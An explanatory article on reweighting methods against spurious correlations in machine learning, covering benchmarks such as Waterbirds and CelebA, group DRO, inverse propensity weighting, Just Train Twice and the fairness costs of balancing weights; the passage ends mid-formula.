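# Reweighting methods against spurious correlations: inverse propensity weighting, Just Train Twice and related techniques

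## Spurious correlations and how they are measured

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails where people later use the model. A common example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels in photographs. Cows mostly stand on pasture and camels in desert, so the colour of the ground nearly always predicts the animal, and a classifier that relies on it will label a cow on yellow ground a camel.

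Reweighting methods are one family of remedies that keep the model and the data but change how much each training example counts, so that the few cows on sand have more influence than their number alone would give them. Inverse propensity weighting computes the weights from the known or estimated link between the pattern and the label (the correct answer for each training example). *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a first model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

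Statisticians call a correlation between two things spurious when neither causes the other. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the machine learning literature and found very few papers that rely on a causal definition. Researchers mostly ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it does harm. These criteria can disagree with the statistical definition. For example, the range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so neither causes the other, but one predicts the other fairly well and will continue to do so. By contrast, a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to pick out a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token's position differs slightly between hospitals, so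 there is no reason to expect the pattern to hold at a new one.

For reweighting, a correlation is spurious if it does not hold on new data. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) also defines the term this way. A spurious attribute is a property of the input, such as a background or a word, that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. A core feature is the part of the input that determines the label wherever the model is used.

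### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset in which they controlled the spurious attribute by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as "waterbird" and all other species as "landbird". The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious attribute.

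A group consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute. Waterbirds has two labels and two backgrounds, so it has four groups. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) gives their sizes in the training set: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, for a total of 4,795 images. The landbirds on land and the waterbirds on water are aligned examples, because each has the background that usually accompanies its label. The other 240 images are conflicting examples.

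The much-used table in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the same four counts but exchanges "land" and "water" for both the birds and the backgrounds, so the 56 waterbirds on land are wrongly listed as 56 landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, name waterbirds on land as the group of 56. Liu and colleagues put that group at 1.2% of the training data and all waterbirds at 23%, which fits 56 and 1,113 out of 4,795. With the names exchanged, waterbirds would make up 77%. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) has a smaller, harmless discrepancy, with twelve fewer pictures in the largest group and twelve more among the waterbirds on water, but the same total.

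A classifier can label most of the training set correctly from the background alone. Of the 3,554 pictures with a land background, 98.4% show a landbird, and of the 1,241 with a water background, 85.2% show a waterbird. The best rule that uses only the background is therefore to answer "landbird" on land and "waterbird" on water. This rule is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 pictures, or 95.0% of the training set, whereas always answering "landbird" would be right on 76.8%. The 240 pictures that the background rule gets wrong are exactly the conflicting ones.

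### Average loss and worst-group loss

Ordinary training is called ERM, for empirical risk minimization. It adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize the average loss over all n training examples, where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; x, y), summed over all training examples (x, y).

Write L_g(θ) for the average loss within group g and n_g for the size of that group. Then the same quantity is

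Σ (n_g / n) · L_g(θ), summed over the groups g.

ERM weights each group in proportion to its size. In Waterbirds, landbirds on land carry 73% of the weight and waterbirds on land 1.2%. Suppose, for illustration, that a second classifier used only the shape of the bird and was right on 94% of every group. If all errors count equally, ERM selects the background rule because its average accuracy is one point higher, even though it misclassifies every example in two of the four groups.

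Real networks can use both features at once, and which one dominates depends on more than the counts. Sreekumar and Boddeti list several explanations from earlier work: the core feature may only partly predict the label, training may favour simple features over complicated ones, or the spurious attribute may be present in most of the data. In their own experiments on small synthetic datasets, plain ERM worked well when the core feature was easy to learn, until the samples that broke the correlation fell to about 1% of the data. When the core feature was harder to learn, networks of a given size relied more on the spurious one, so the effect of a 95% correlation depends on the task.

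Average accuracy hides such failures, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The background rule has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM network until it fitted every Waterbirds training picture, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds is conventionally weighted by each group's share of the training set. The test set has as many landbirds on land as on water, and likewise for waterbirds, so a classifier that used only the background would score 50% if every test image counted equally. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four group accuracies by the training proportions, which raises that score to 95%. They balanced the test set because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure, and they could do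 so only because they made the images themselves.

Balance also matters for the validation set, the examples that researchers hold back to choose settings such as the length of training. The usual Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, so each bird accounts for about 0.75 percentage points of the accuracy on that group. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* uses a validation set as skewed as the training set, with 13 waterbirds on land, so each bird accounts for nearly 8 points.

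If the worst group is what counts, one can train for it directly. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization over groups), in the version of Sagawa and colleagues, chooses θ to minimize

max over g of L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(θ; x, y), summed over the examples of group g.

Group DRO is named after distributionally robust optimization, a wider class of methods that train a model for the worst of a set of possible test distributions. In group DRO, that set contains all mixtures of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest group loss, and it is enough to minimize that loss.

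The training algorithm for group DRO keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and then updates the network on each example in proportion to its group's weight. This requires a group label for every training example, though none when the model is in use, so Liu and colleagues treat group DRO as an upper bound on what methods without those training labels can achieve. Because networks tend to do much worse on small groups at test time than in training, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant to tune. In Waterbirds this term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training concentrates on the smaller group. The group DRO scores that Liu and colleagues quote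 for Waterbirds and CelebA include this adjustment.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that group DRO can be treated as reweighting with well-chosen weights when the loss is convex in the parameters, roughly when it has a single valley. Some fixed set of weights then exists for which the group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and for nonconvex losses they give a counterexample with one parameter and two data points. A compromise value of the parameter keeps the larger of the two losses at 0.6, but for any choice of weights, the weighted loss is lowest at one of two other values, where one of the points has a loss of 1.0. Minimizing a loss with fixed weights may therefore fail to find the solution that is best for the worst group.

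### Three other benchmarks

Three more datasets recur beside Waterbirds, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still counts all four among the established benchmarks.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures.

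In MultiNLI, each example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest of the six groups, where the second sentence contains one of these words but follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

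CivilComments is a dataset of comments from online forums. The task is to classify each comment as toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious attribute is whether it mentions a demographic identity (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, another religion, Black or White). Splitting the comments by toxicity and by whether they mention any of these identities gives four groups, the smallest of which is the 12,731 toxic comments that mention none. Liu and colleagues instead report worst-group accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of an identity with a label.

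The training counts below are those of Idrissi and colleagues, with the Waterbirds names put right.

| Dataset | Label | Training examples, by value of the spurious attribute | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land: 3,498 | water: 184 |
| | waterbird | land: 56 | water: 1,057 |
| CelebA | not blond | female: 71,629 | male: 66,874 |
| | blond | female: 22,880 | male: 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation: 57,498 | negation: 11,158 |
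| | entailment | no negation: 67,376 | negation: 1,521 |
| | neutral | no negation: 66,630 | negation: 1,992 |
| CivilComments | not toxic | no identity: 148,186 | identity: 90,337 |
| | toxic | no identity: 12,731 | identity: 17,784 |

The attribute is a close proxy for the label only in Waterbirds. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everybody. In MultiNLI, 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but only 7% of all pairs contain such a word. The terms "aligned" and "conflicting" therefore fit these two datasets less well. Liu and colleagues class women who are not blond as conflicting examples, although these women are the largest group in CelebA. The researchers see no clear way to divide MultiNLI or CivilComments into aligned and conflicting examples.

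The counts also combine spurious correlation with class imbalance, where one label is much rarer than another. *Change is Hard* (2023) treats these as separate kinds of shift and notes that real datasets often contain several kinds together. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird. If a method raises accuracy on waterbirds on land, part of the gain may come from compensating for the shortage of waterbirds across all backgrounds.

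### What reweighting assumes

All reweighting methods minimize a weighted loss, Σ w · ℓ(θ; x, y), where the weight w is larger for examples that break the correlation. If the weights give all four Waterbirds groups the same total, the background no longer predicts the bird, and the accuracy of a rule that uses only the background drops from 95% to 50%. A model then has to use the bird itself to do well. This argument holds only if four conditions are met.

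1. Independence of attribute and label is the right aim. In Waterbirds it is, because the researchers pasted in the backgrounds and a forest reveals nothing about what a bird is. Elsewhere someone has to judge. An attribute may carry real information about the label in the place where the model will work, and weights that remove the link discard that information.

2. The examples that deserve more weight can be found. With group labels this is a matter of counting, but the labels are expensive: for CivilComments, someone has to mark every identity that each comment mentions. Just Train Twice uses a first model's errors as a substitute, which helps to the extent that the errors fall on the right examples. Such examples must also exist. As Sreekumar and Boddeti point out, a model can separate spurious from core features only if the training set contains cases in which the correlation fails.

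3. The network responds to the weights. Many networks are overparameterized, meaning that they have enough parameters to fit every training example, if necessary by memorizing it. Once the loss is close to zero on each example, the weighted sum is close to zero for any choice of weights, and so is the maximum in group DRO. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argue that such a network may keep using the spurious attribute for the majority and memorize the few examples that contradict it.

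4. Success can be recognised. Average accuracy will not do, since the background rule scores 95%. To choose between models by their worst group, one needs group labels on the validation set at least, and Idrissi and colleagues found that the labels matter more there than in training. Somebody must therefore know what the spurious attribute is before the work starts, which Liu and colleagues expect to be difficult in many real applications.

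## Inverse propensity weighting

Inverse propensity weighting comes from causal inference, where researchers use it to estimate the effect of a treatment that was not assigned at random. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, for example, treated patients may do worse than untreated ones even if the drug works. Severity is then a confounder, a variable that affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare. In 1983, Rosenbaum and Rubin defined the propensity score as the probability of receiving the treatment given such background variables. According to *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020), adjusting for this score is enough to remove the bias due to all observed confounders.

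The method weights each treated patient by one over the propensity, and each untreated patient by one over the probability of going untreated. Suppose a hospital has 100 severe and 100 mild cases, doctors treat 80 of the severe and 20 of the mild ones, and the drug raises the recovery rate from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. Then 58% of the treated patients recover and 72% of the untreated, so the drug looks harmful. With the weights, each treated severe case counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each treated mild case 1/0.2 = 5 times, so the treated group counts as 100 severe and 100 mild cases. The same is true of the untreated group. The weighted recovery rates are 70% with the drug and 60% without it, and the difference of 10 percentage points is the true effect. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues,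 2024) describes the weighted data as a pseudo-population that resembles a randomized trial, because treatment and confounder are independent in it.

### The weight for a classifier

In classification, the label takes the place of the treatment and the spurious attribute that of the confounder. Write x for the input, y for the label and a for the attribute. The training examples come from the distribution

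p(x, y, a) = p(y, a) · p(x | y, a).

The target distribution keeps the second factor and replaces the first by a product:

p°(x, y, a) = p(y) · p(a) · p(x | y, a).

Each label and each attribute value is as common as before, and the inputs within each group look the same, but the attribute no longer predicts the label. The weight is the ratio of the two distributions:

w(y, a) = p(y) p(a) / p(y, a) = p(y) / p(y | a) = p(a) / p(a | y).

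Either of the two conditional probabilities can serve as the propensity, since both give the same weight. Now let L(y, a) be the average loss of some model on the group with label y and attribute a. The expected weighted loss on the training distribution is

Σ p(y, a) · w(y, a) · L(y, a) = Σ p(y) p(a) · L(y, a), summed over all groups.

The factor p(y, a) cancels, leaving the model's expected loss on the target distribution. Minimizing the weighted loss therefore amounts to training on data in which attribute and label are independent. Importance weighting in general relies on the same cancellation. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes uses of importance weighting in many areas of machine learning.

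Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give a reason to train for p° even when nobody knows how often birds and backgrounds will coincide where the model is used. They assume that label and attribute are correlated without either causing the other, that both shape the input, and that the core feature can be recovered from the input. They consider the family of distributions that differ from the training distribution only in how often each attribute value accompanies each label. Under p°, the best possible predictor uses only the core feature, and such a predictor has the same expected loss on every distribution in the family.

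### The weights in Waterbirds

Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the training set, and 74.1% of the pictures have a land background. If bird and background were independent, 17.2% of the pictures, or about 825 of the 4,795, would show waterbirds on land. There are only 56, so each gets a weight of 825/56 = 14.7. The same calculation gives weights of 5.2 for landbirds on water, 0.78 for landbirds on land and 0.27 for waterbirds on water. In the weighted data, waterbirds make up 23.2% of the pictures on either background. Predicting the bird from the background alone is 95.0% accurate on the original data but 62.9% accurate on the weighted data, below the 76.8% for always answering "landbird".

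The price is precision. If the loss varies equally around its mean for every example, with variance σ², the variance of a weighted average is σ² · Σw² / (Σw)². An unweighted average of m examples has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. In Waterbirds, the weights sum to 4,795 and their squares to about 19,300, so the effective sample size is about 1,190, a quarter of the training set. The 56 waterbirds on land account for 63% of the sum of squares. The formula is only a rough guide, because losses usually vary more in some groups than in others.

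Many papers leave out the numerator and weight each example by the inverse of a propensity or of its group's frequency. This also makes attribute and label independent, but under a different target distribution. All weights in the table are scaled to an average of one.

| Weight proportional to | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water | Effective sample size |
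|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4,795 |
| p(y) p(a) / p(y, a) | 14.7 | 5.2 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 1,190 |
| 1 / p(a given y) | 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 910 |
| 1 / p(y, a) | 21.4 | 6.5 | 0.34 | 1.13 | 650 |
| 1 / p(y given a) | 31.7 | 3.4 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 385 |

Weighting by 1/p(a | y) makes the two backgrounds equally common, and weighting by 1/p(y | a) does the same for the two kinds of bird. Weighting by one over the group frequency, 1/p(y, a), does both. This reduces the effective sample size by nearly half compared with the full balancing weight, but it suits worst-group accuracy better because each group gets a quarter of the total weight, whereas the full balancing weight gives waterbirds on water only 6%.

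The amount by which weighting reduces precision depends on the dataset. In CelebA, blond men get a balancing weight of 7.3, while the other three groups get weights between 0.6 and 1.1. The effective sample size is about 118,000, or 73% of the 162,770 examples.

### What the derivation assumes

The weight contains p(y, a), so computing it requires either records of the attribute or a way to estimate it. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) call the problem mathematically intractable if the attribute is entirely hidden and has no proxy. *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps* (2021) derives resampling weights from a causal diagram, after first checking whether the observed variables determine the target distribution. If they do not, no technique can remove the bias.

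Overlap means that every combination of label and attribute occurs in the training data. If the 56 waterbirds on land were missing, the formula would divide by zero for that group, and a land background would still imply a landbird with certainty, however the other three groups were weighted. A combination can also be present but too rare to be useful, and this happens quickly as the number of attribute values grows. In CivilComments, marking each of eight identities as mentioned or not gives 256 combinations, or 512 groups with the two labels. Tan and colleagues describe the same problem in clinical data with hundreds of rare diagnoses or medications, where the rarest category needed for the analysis limits the effective sample size.

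The derivation also assumes that p(x | y, a) stays fixed. Weights change how much each combination of label and attribute counts, but not what its examples look like. The land backgrounds are all forest, so no weighting can prepare a model for waterbirds on a beach or in a car park. Makar and colleagues also assume that the label proportions stay the same. If they change in a known way, one can multiply each weight by the label's new share divided by its old share. Finally, the method assumes that making the label and attribute independent is the right aim.

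Tan and colleagues tested a case in which most of these assumptions hold by construction. They used three collections of text, each drawn from two sources. In the training sets, about 20% of the texts from one source and 80% from the other had the positive label, and the test set reversed these proportions. The source of each text was recorded, all four combinations of source and label had many texts, and training and test texts came from the same pool. The balancing weights would be only 2.5 and 0.625, giving an effective sample size of 64% of the actual one.

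Tan and colleagues balanced the data by sampling instead of weighting the loss. Repeating examples of the smaller groups raised worst-group accuracy from 0.57 to 0.64 on average over the three collections, and discarding examples of the larger groups raised it to 0.65. None of the other 15 methods exceeded 0.62, and group DRO, which also uses the recorded source, stayed at 0.57. The gain was uneven. On predicting the deaths of hospital patients from clinical notes, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.37 to 0.47, still below the 0.5 expected from guessing randomly between two labels.

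### Extreme weights

Weights can be correct on average and still work badly on a finite dataset, as *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (2020) notes for propensity weights in general. Training networks on small random batches makes the problem worse. A batch of 128 Waterbirds pictures contains 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, and 22% of batches contain none. Each one counts 19 times as much as a landbird on land, so the direction of the update depends heavily on which of the 56 such pictures the batch includes.

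A common remedy is to clip the weights at a maximum value. In Waterbirds, a maximum of 5 raises the effective sample size from 1,190 to about 2,170. But waterbirds then make up 9% of the weighted pictures on land and 24% of those on water, so the background predicts the bird again. With a maximum of 10, the shares are 17% on land and 23% on water, and the effective sample size is about 1,610.

Kimura and Hino describe two smoother alternatives. One raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1/2, the effective sample size in Waterbirds recovers to about 3,810, but after weighting, waterbirds make up only 6.5% of the pictures on land and 57% of those on water, which undoes much of the correction. The other replaces each weight w with w / (1 − λ + λw), which can never exceed 1/λ. Both methods make the estimate more stable but introduce some bias.

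Trimming goes further and removes examples whose propensity is below a threshold. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) lists it among remedies for small propensities. In a medical study, trimming narrows the question to patients who might plausibly have received either treatment. But here the propensity of "waterbird" given land is 1.6%, so a threshold of 5% would delete all 56 waterbirds on land and remove the overlap that the method needs.

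Normalizing means dividing the weighted loss by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of examples. When the weights come from the group counts, they already sum to the number of examples, so normalizing changes nothing. Weights from a fitted model may not sum to that number, and *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* recommends the normalized version whenever the propensities are estimates. Normalizing introduces a small bias that vanishes as the dataset grows. Normalizing within each batch does more harm, because a heavily weighted example increases the sum that divides its own loss and so loses part of its influence.

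Makar and colleagues keep the weights and reduce the variance by adding a penalty that grows when the network's internal representation differs between the two values of the attribute. Without the weights, this penalty would push the network to discard information about the bird. Waterbirds make up 1.6% of the pictures on land and 85% of those on water, so even a representation of only the bird would differ between backgrounds. After weighting, waterbirds make up the same share of pictures on both backgrounds, and only traces of the background itself cause a difference.

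### Estimating the propensity

When the attribute takes many values or varies continuously, there are no groups to count. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses permutation weighting in this situation, with estimated attribute values. The method shuffles the attribute values among the examples, which breaks their link with the labels, and trains a classifier to distinguish shuffled pairs of label and attribute from real ones. If the classifier gives a pair the probability η of being shuffled, the pair's weight is η / (1 − η). In Waterbirds, shuffling would produce about 825 waterbirds on land, against 56 real ones. The ideal η is then 825/881, and the weight is again 825/56 = 14.7. Tan and colleagues still count continuous attributes among the open problems, partly because no good benchmarks exist for them.

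Dividing by an estimated propensity magnifies the estimate's errors when the propensity is small. If the true propensity is 1.6% and the estimate is half a percentage point too low, the factor 1/p rises from about 63 to 91. The same error at a propensity of 85% changes the factor by less than 1%. *Towards Representation Learning for Weighting Problems in Design-Based Causal Inference* (2024) warns of such large errors when the fitted model has the wrong form. The paper on *balance* (2023), a software package for correcting survey samples, adds that propensities estimated from many variables can vary a great deal from sample to sample.

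The form of the propensity model can affect the estimate even when no weights are extreme. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) estimates a rate for a whole set of problems from only those that a language model answered correctly, weighting each by the inverse of its estimated chance of being answered correctly. The directly measured rate was 50.7%. With propensities from a logistic curve, no weight exceeded 3.83, and the weighted estimate was 56.4%, which removed 23% of the unweighted estimate's error. With a separate propensity for each stratum, the estimate was 55.5%, which removed 34%. The remaining error may come from errors in the propensities or from differences between the problems that neither model included.

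#### Propensities from a language model

*FAST* (Chai, Pryzant and colleagues, 2022) applied estimated propensities to systems that generate text with a requested property, such as a short or long headline for a news article. In the training data, the article predicts the length of its headline, so the system learns to base the length partly on the article instead of only on the request. An ordinary system produced the requested length 89.6% of the time when the request matched the original headline's length, and 64.1% of the time when it did not.

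Here the property acts as the label and the article as the spurious attribute. Since every article is different, Chai and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to predict the property from the article, and used its probability for the actual property as the propensity. On new articles, its top prediction was right 73% of the time, against 64% for always choosing the more common length. They then drew a new training set with replacement, selecting each example with probability inversely proportional to its propensity. They did the same for two other tasks: writing the next sentence of a conference's summary review, with nine types of sentence, and writing search advertisements, with nine types of appeal.

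| Task | RoBERTa's accuracy, original → resampled data (chance) | Text has the requested property, ordinary → resampled training |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 80% → 52% (50%) | 78.0% → 79.0% |
| Summary reviews | 60% → 18% (11%) | 76.5% → 71.2% |
| Advertisements | 45% → 11% (11%) | 68.1% → 70.1% |

By the first measure, resampling removed most of the correlation. But this test is partly circular, because the weights came from RoBERTa's probabilities, and it can't detect a correlation that RoBERTa missed. The systems improved little on two tasks and did worse on average on the third, although results there varied widely between runs. Their output also shared slightly fewer words with the reference texts on all three tasks. Human judges found no clear difference in how well the two systems' advertisements followed the request.

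Chai and colleagues blame the repeated examples, which a network can memorize. In the summary reviews, the rarest of the nine types has 24 examples among more than 5,000. Weights without a numerator make all types equally common, so exact propensities would draw each of those 24 examples over 20 times on average. When Chai and colleagues instead drew 10,000 headlines without repetition, the share with the right length rose from 71.9% to 74.2%, with no significant loss in overlap with the reference texts. This supports their explanation, at least for headlines. Their preferred method, which generates new texts for the missing combinations and discards those that lack the requested property, reached 82.5%, 87.1% and 80.5% on the three tasks.

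Examples with a wrong label tend to have a low propensity, so resampling selects them more often. If annotators had mislabeled 1% of the landbirds on land in Waterbirds as waterbirds, those 35 examples would join the 56 real waterbirds on land, and 38% of the most heavily weighted group would have the wrong label.

#### Propensities from a first model's errors

In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) estimate the propensity without a separate model of the attribute. They imagine an ideal dataset in which every attribute value is equally common within each class, and treat the real dataset as what remains after examples went missing at different rates. Weighting each example by 1/p(a | y) restores the balance. Because the attribute is unknown, they split each class into the examples a first model classifies correctly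 and those it gets wrong, and use these groups as proxies for the common and rare attribute values. If the first model is wrong on 10% of a class, those examples get nine times the weight of the others. One passage of the paper uses each group's share of the whole dataset instead of its share of the class, which would estimate p(y, a) and balance the classes as well.

The weights are one of three components in Zhou and Zhu's method. They first train BERT, another pretrained language model, with a penalty that makes the features in its last layer uncorrelated. They then retrain only that layer, using the weights and a term that favours features necessary and sufficient for the prediction. To separate the components' contributions, they used Yelp reviews rewritten in the style of Hemingway or Shakespeare, in which the style was correlated with the rating.

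| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 85.0% |
| Weights only | 85.7% |
| Uncorrelated features only | 86.6% |
| Uncorrelated features and weights | 87.0% |
| All three components | 88.7% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so a gain of 0.7 points from the weights alone is weak evidence that they helped. The weights also had little to correct in this dataset, because 684 of the 898 reviews with the low rating were in Hemingway's style, giving true propensities of 0.76 and 0.24 in that class. On CivilComments and MultiNLI, the complete method reached 70.7% and 75.2%, compared with 57.4% and 67.9% for ERM, but Zhou and Zhu did not measure how much of those gains came from the weights.

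### Errors as crude propensity estimates

Zhou and Zhu regard Just Train Twice as another version of their weighted loss, with a different rule for guessing the propensity. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, interpret a wider class of methods similarly. These methods train a side model to predict the label y from the spurious attribute a, and divide each example's loss by the probability h that the side model assigns to the correct label. If the side model uses only the attribute and its probabilities are accurate, h = p(y | a) and the weight is 1/p(y | a).

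Their derivation calls for p(c | a), but the core feature c is unobserved. They argue that p(y | a) is a good surrogate, because a label is likely given an attribute when its core features are. But p(y | a) is the same for all core features that share a label. If ducks and gulls had the same label, for example, they would get the same weight on a given background, even if the ducks were nearly always on water and the gulls were often on land.

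Just Train Twice is coarser still, because it gives all the errors of its first model the same extra weight. If those errors were exactly the 240 conflicting examples in Waterbirds, repeating them 19 times would reproduce the weights 1/p(a | y) almost exactly, because p(a | y) is close to 0.05 for both conflicting groups and 0.95 for both aligned ones. In CelebA, women outnumber men by 16.5 to 1 among blond people, but the two are nearly equal in number among the others, so a single factor cannot match the propensities in both classes.

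A more basic difficulty is that the first model is trained on the whole input. To the extent that it also learns the core feature, or memorizes the training set, h approaches 1 for every example and the weights become equal, which brings back ordinary training. The result is worse if some labels are uncertain and the model estimates p(y | x) accurately, because dividing by p(y | x) makes all labels equally common for every input, so nothing in the input, including the core feature, predicts the label any more. Chai and colleagues could safely use the whole article because they wanted the headline's length to depend only on the request, but a bird classifier has to get its answer from the picture.

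The first model's errors can also vary within a group, whereas all examples in a group share the same propensity. A waterbird on land that the first model classifies correctly gets no extra weight, though its propensity is as low as that of the other 55. A blurred or mislabeled landbird on land may get a lot of extra weight. Zhou and Zhu acknowledge that their loss remains biased if the estimated propensities are inaccurate. On the Yelp reviews, worst-group accuracy was 88.7% with their weights, 88.3% with those of Just Train Twice, and 89.2% with those of AFR (automatic feature reweighting), which also relies on the first model's performance. Each was run only once, so differences this small do not show which rule comes closest to the true propensities.

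## When the attribute and the label should not be made independent

Balancing discards no useful information in Waterbirds, because the researchers created the link between bird and background. In medicine and language, the link between attribute and label is often partly real. A disease may be more common in one population than in another, and a sentence may contradict another because it contains the word "not".

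### Populations that differ in prevalence

The balancing weight p(y) p(a) / p(y, a) is also one of the remedies for discrimination that Kamiran and Calders surveyed and extended in 2012, where the attribute is a sensitive one such as sex or race. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues tested these weights on simulated data in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026). In their fairness study, unlike in a benchmark such as Waterbirds, the link between attribute and label is real and as strong in the test data as in the training data.

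Each simulated dataset has 10,000 people from two populations, A and B. In B, 10% have the condition that the model should detect. In A, 7%, 10% or 13.5% have it, and A makes up either 20% or 50% of the data, which gives six combinations. Three other variables also affect each person's risk, but they have the same distribution in both populations. Every label is correct. Ionescu and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on 70% of the data, with and without the weights, and tested them on the rest. They repeated this 3,000 times.

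The main measure is the false negative rate, the share of true cases that the classifier misses. When A was the minority and had the higher prevalence, the weights raised its false negative rate under logistic regression from 30.7% to 36.8%, while the rate in B fell by about 2 points. The difference between the populations shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but 74% of this apparent gain in fairness came from missing more cases in A. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so the shift could not be detected from accuracy alone.

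| Population with the higher prevalence | Its share of the data | Shift in its log-odds | Change in its false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (13.5%, against 10%) | 20% | −0.26 | +6.1 points | 82 |
| A (13.5%, against 10%) | 50% | −0.16 | +3.6 points | 48 |
| B (10%, against 7%) | 50% | −0.18 | +5.3 points | 53 |
| B (10%, against 7%) | 80% | −0.07 | +2.0 points | 20 |

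The shift in log-odds explains most of this pattern. In the first row, overall prevalence is 10.7%, so a case in A gets a weight of 10.7/13.5 = 0.79 and a non-case a weight of 89.3/86.5 = 1.03. The weights multiply the odds of illness by 0.77 for every member of A, whatever their other characteristics. Someone with a true risk of 56% therefore gets a prediction just under 50% and counts as healthy. The shift is largest for a small population because the larger population mostly determines the overall prevalence.

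The damage affects only people near the threshold. In Waterbirds, the same calculation multiplies the odds of "waterbird" on a land background by about 19, which matters mainly when the bird is blurred and the background might be the best evidence available.

The false negative rate of a higher-prevalence minority rose under all six classifiers, by between 3.9 points (gradient boosting) and 6.2 points (logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients). The decision tree had almost no gap between the populations before weighting, and weighting created a gap of 4.3 points. The simulation is simple, because only the population label distinguishes A from B, whereas in real records many other variables are correlated with that label. Ionescu and colleagues also tried only one decision threshold.

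Reweighting may correct part of the bias when the records miss cases. Women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened for postpartum depression, so their recorded prevalence may be low even if their true prevalence is high. The weights would then raise their predicted risk. *Preparing for the bedside* suspects a problem of this kind in its own data, because its health system's rates of postpartum depression probably reflected who got treatment.

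Some of the same researchers had already seen the harmful direction in real data. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) predicted the results of questionnaires that one hospital routinely gives after birth. Among its 19,430 patients, those from minorities were more likely than non-Hispanic White patients to screen positive. Weighting moved the models' false negative rate for minority patients from 18.4 points below the rate for White patients to 1.8 points above it. Wong and colleagues warn that the weights can introduce a new bias against minority patients. But a questionnaire is an imperfect measure of illness too, and real data can't show how much of the difference in prevalence is true, whereas the true prevalence is known in the simulation.

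Often a link is partly legitimate. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) gives a formula for the part of a difference between populations A and B that an acceptable variable e explains:

D = Σ (P(e | A) − P(e | B)) · P*(+ | e), summed over the values of e.

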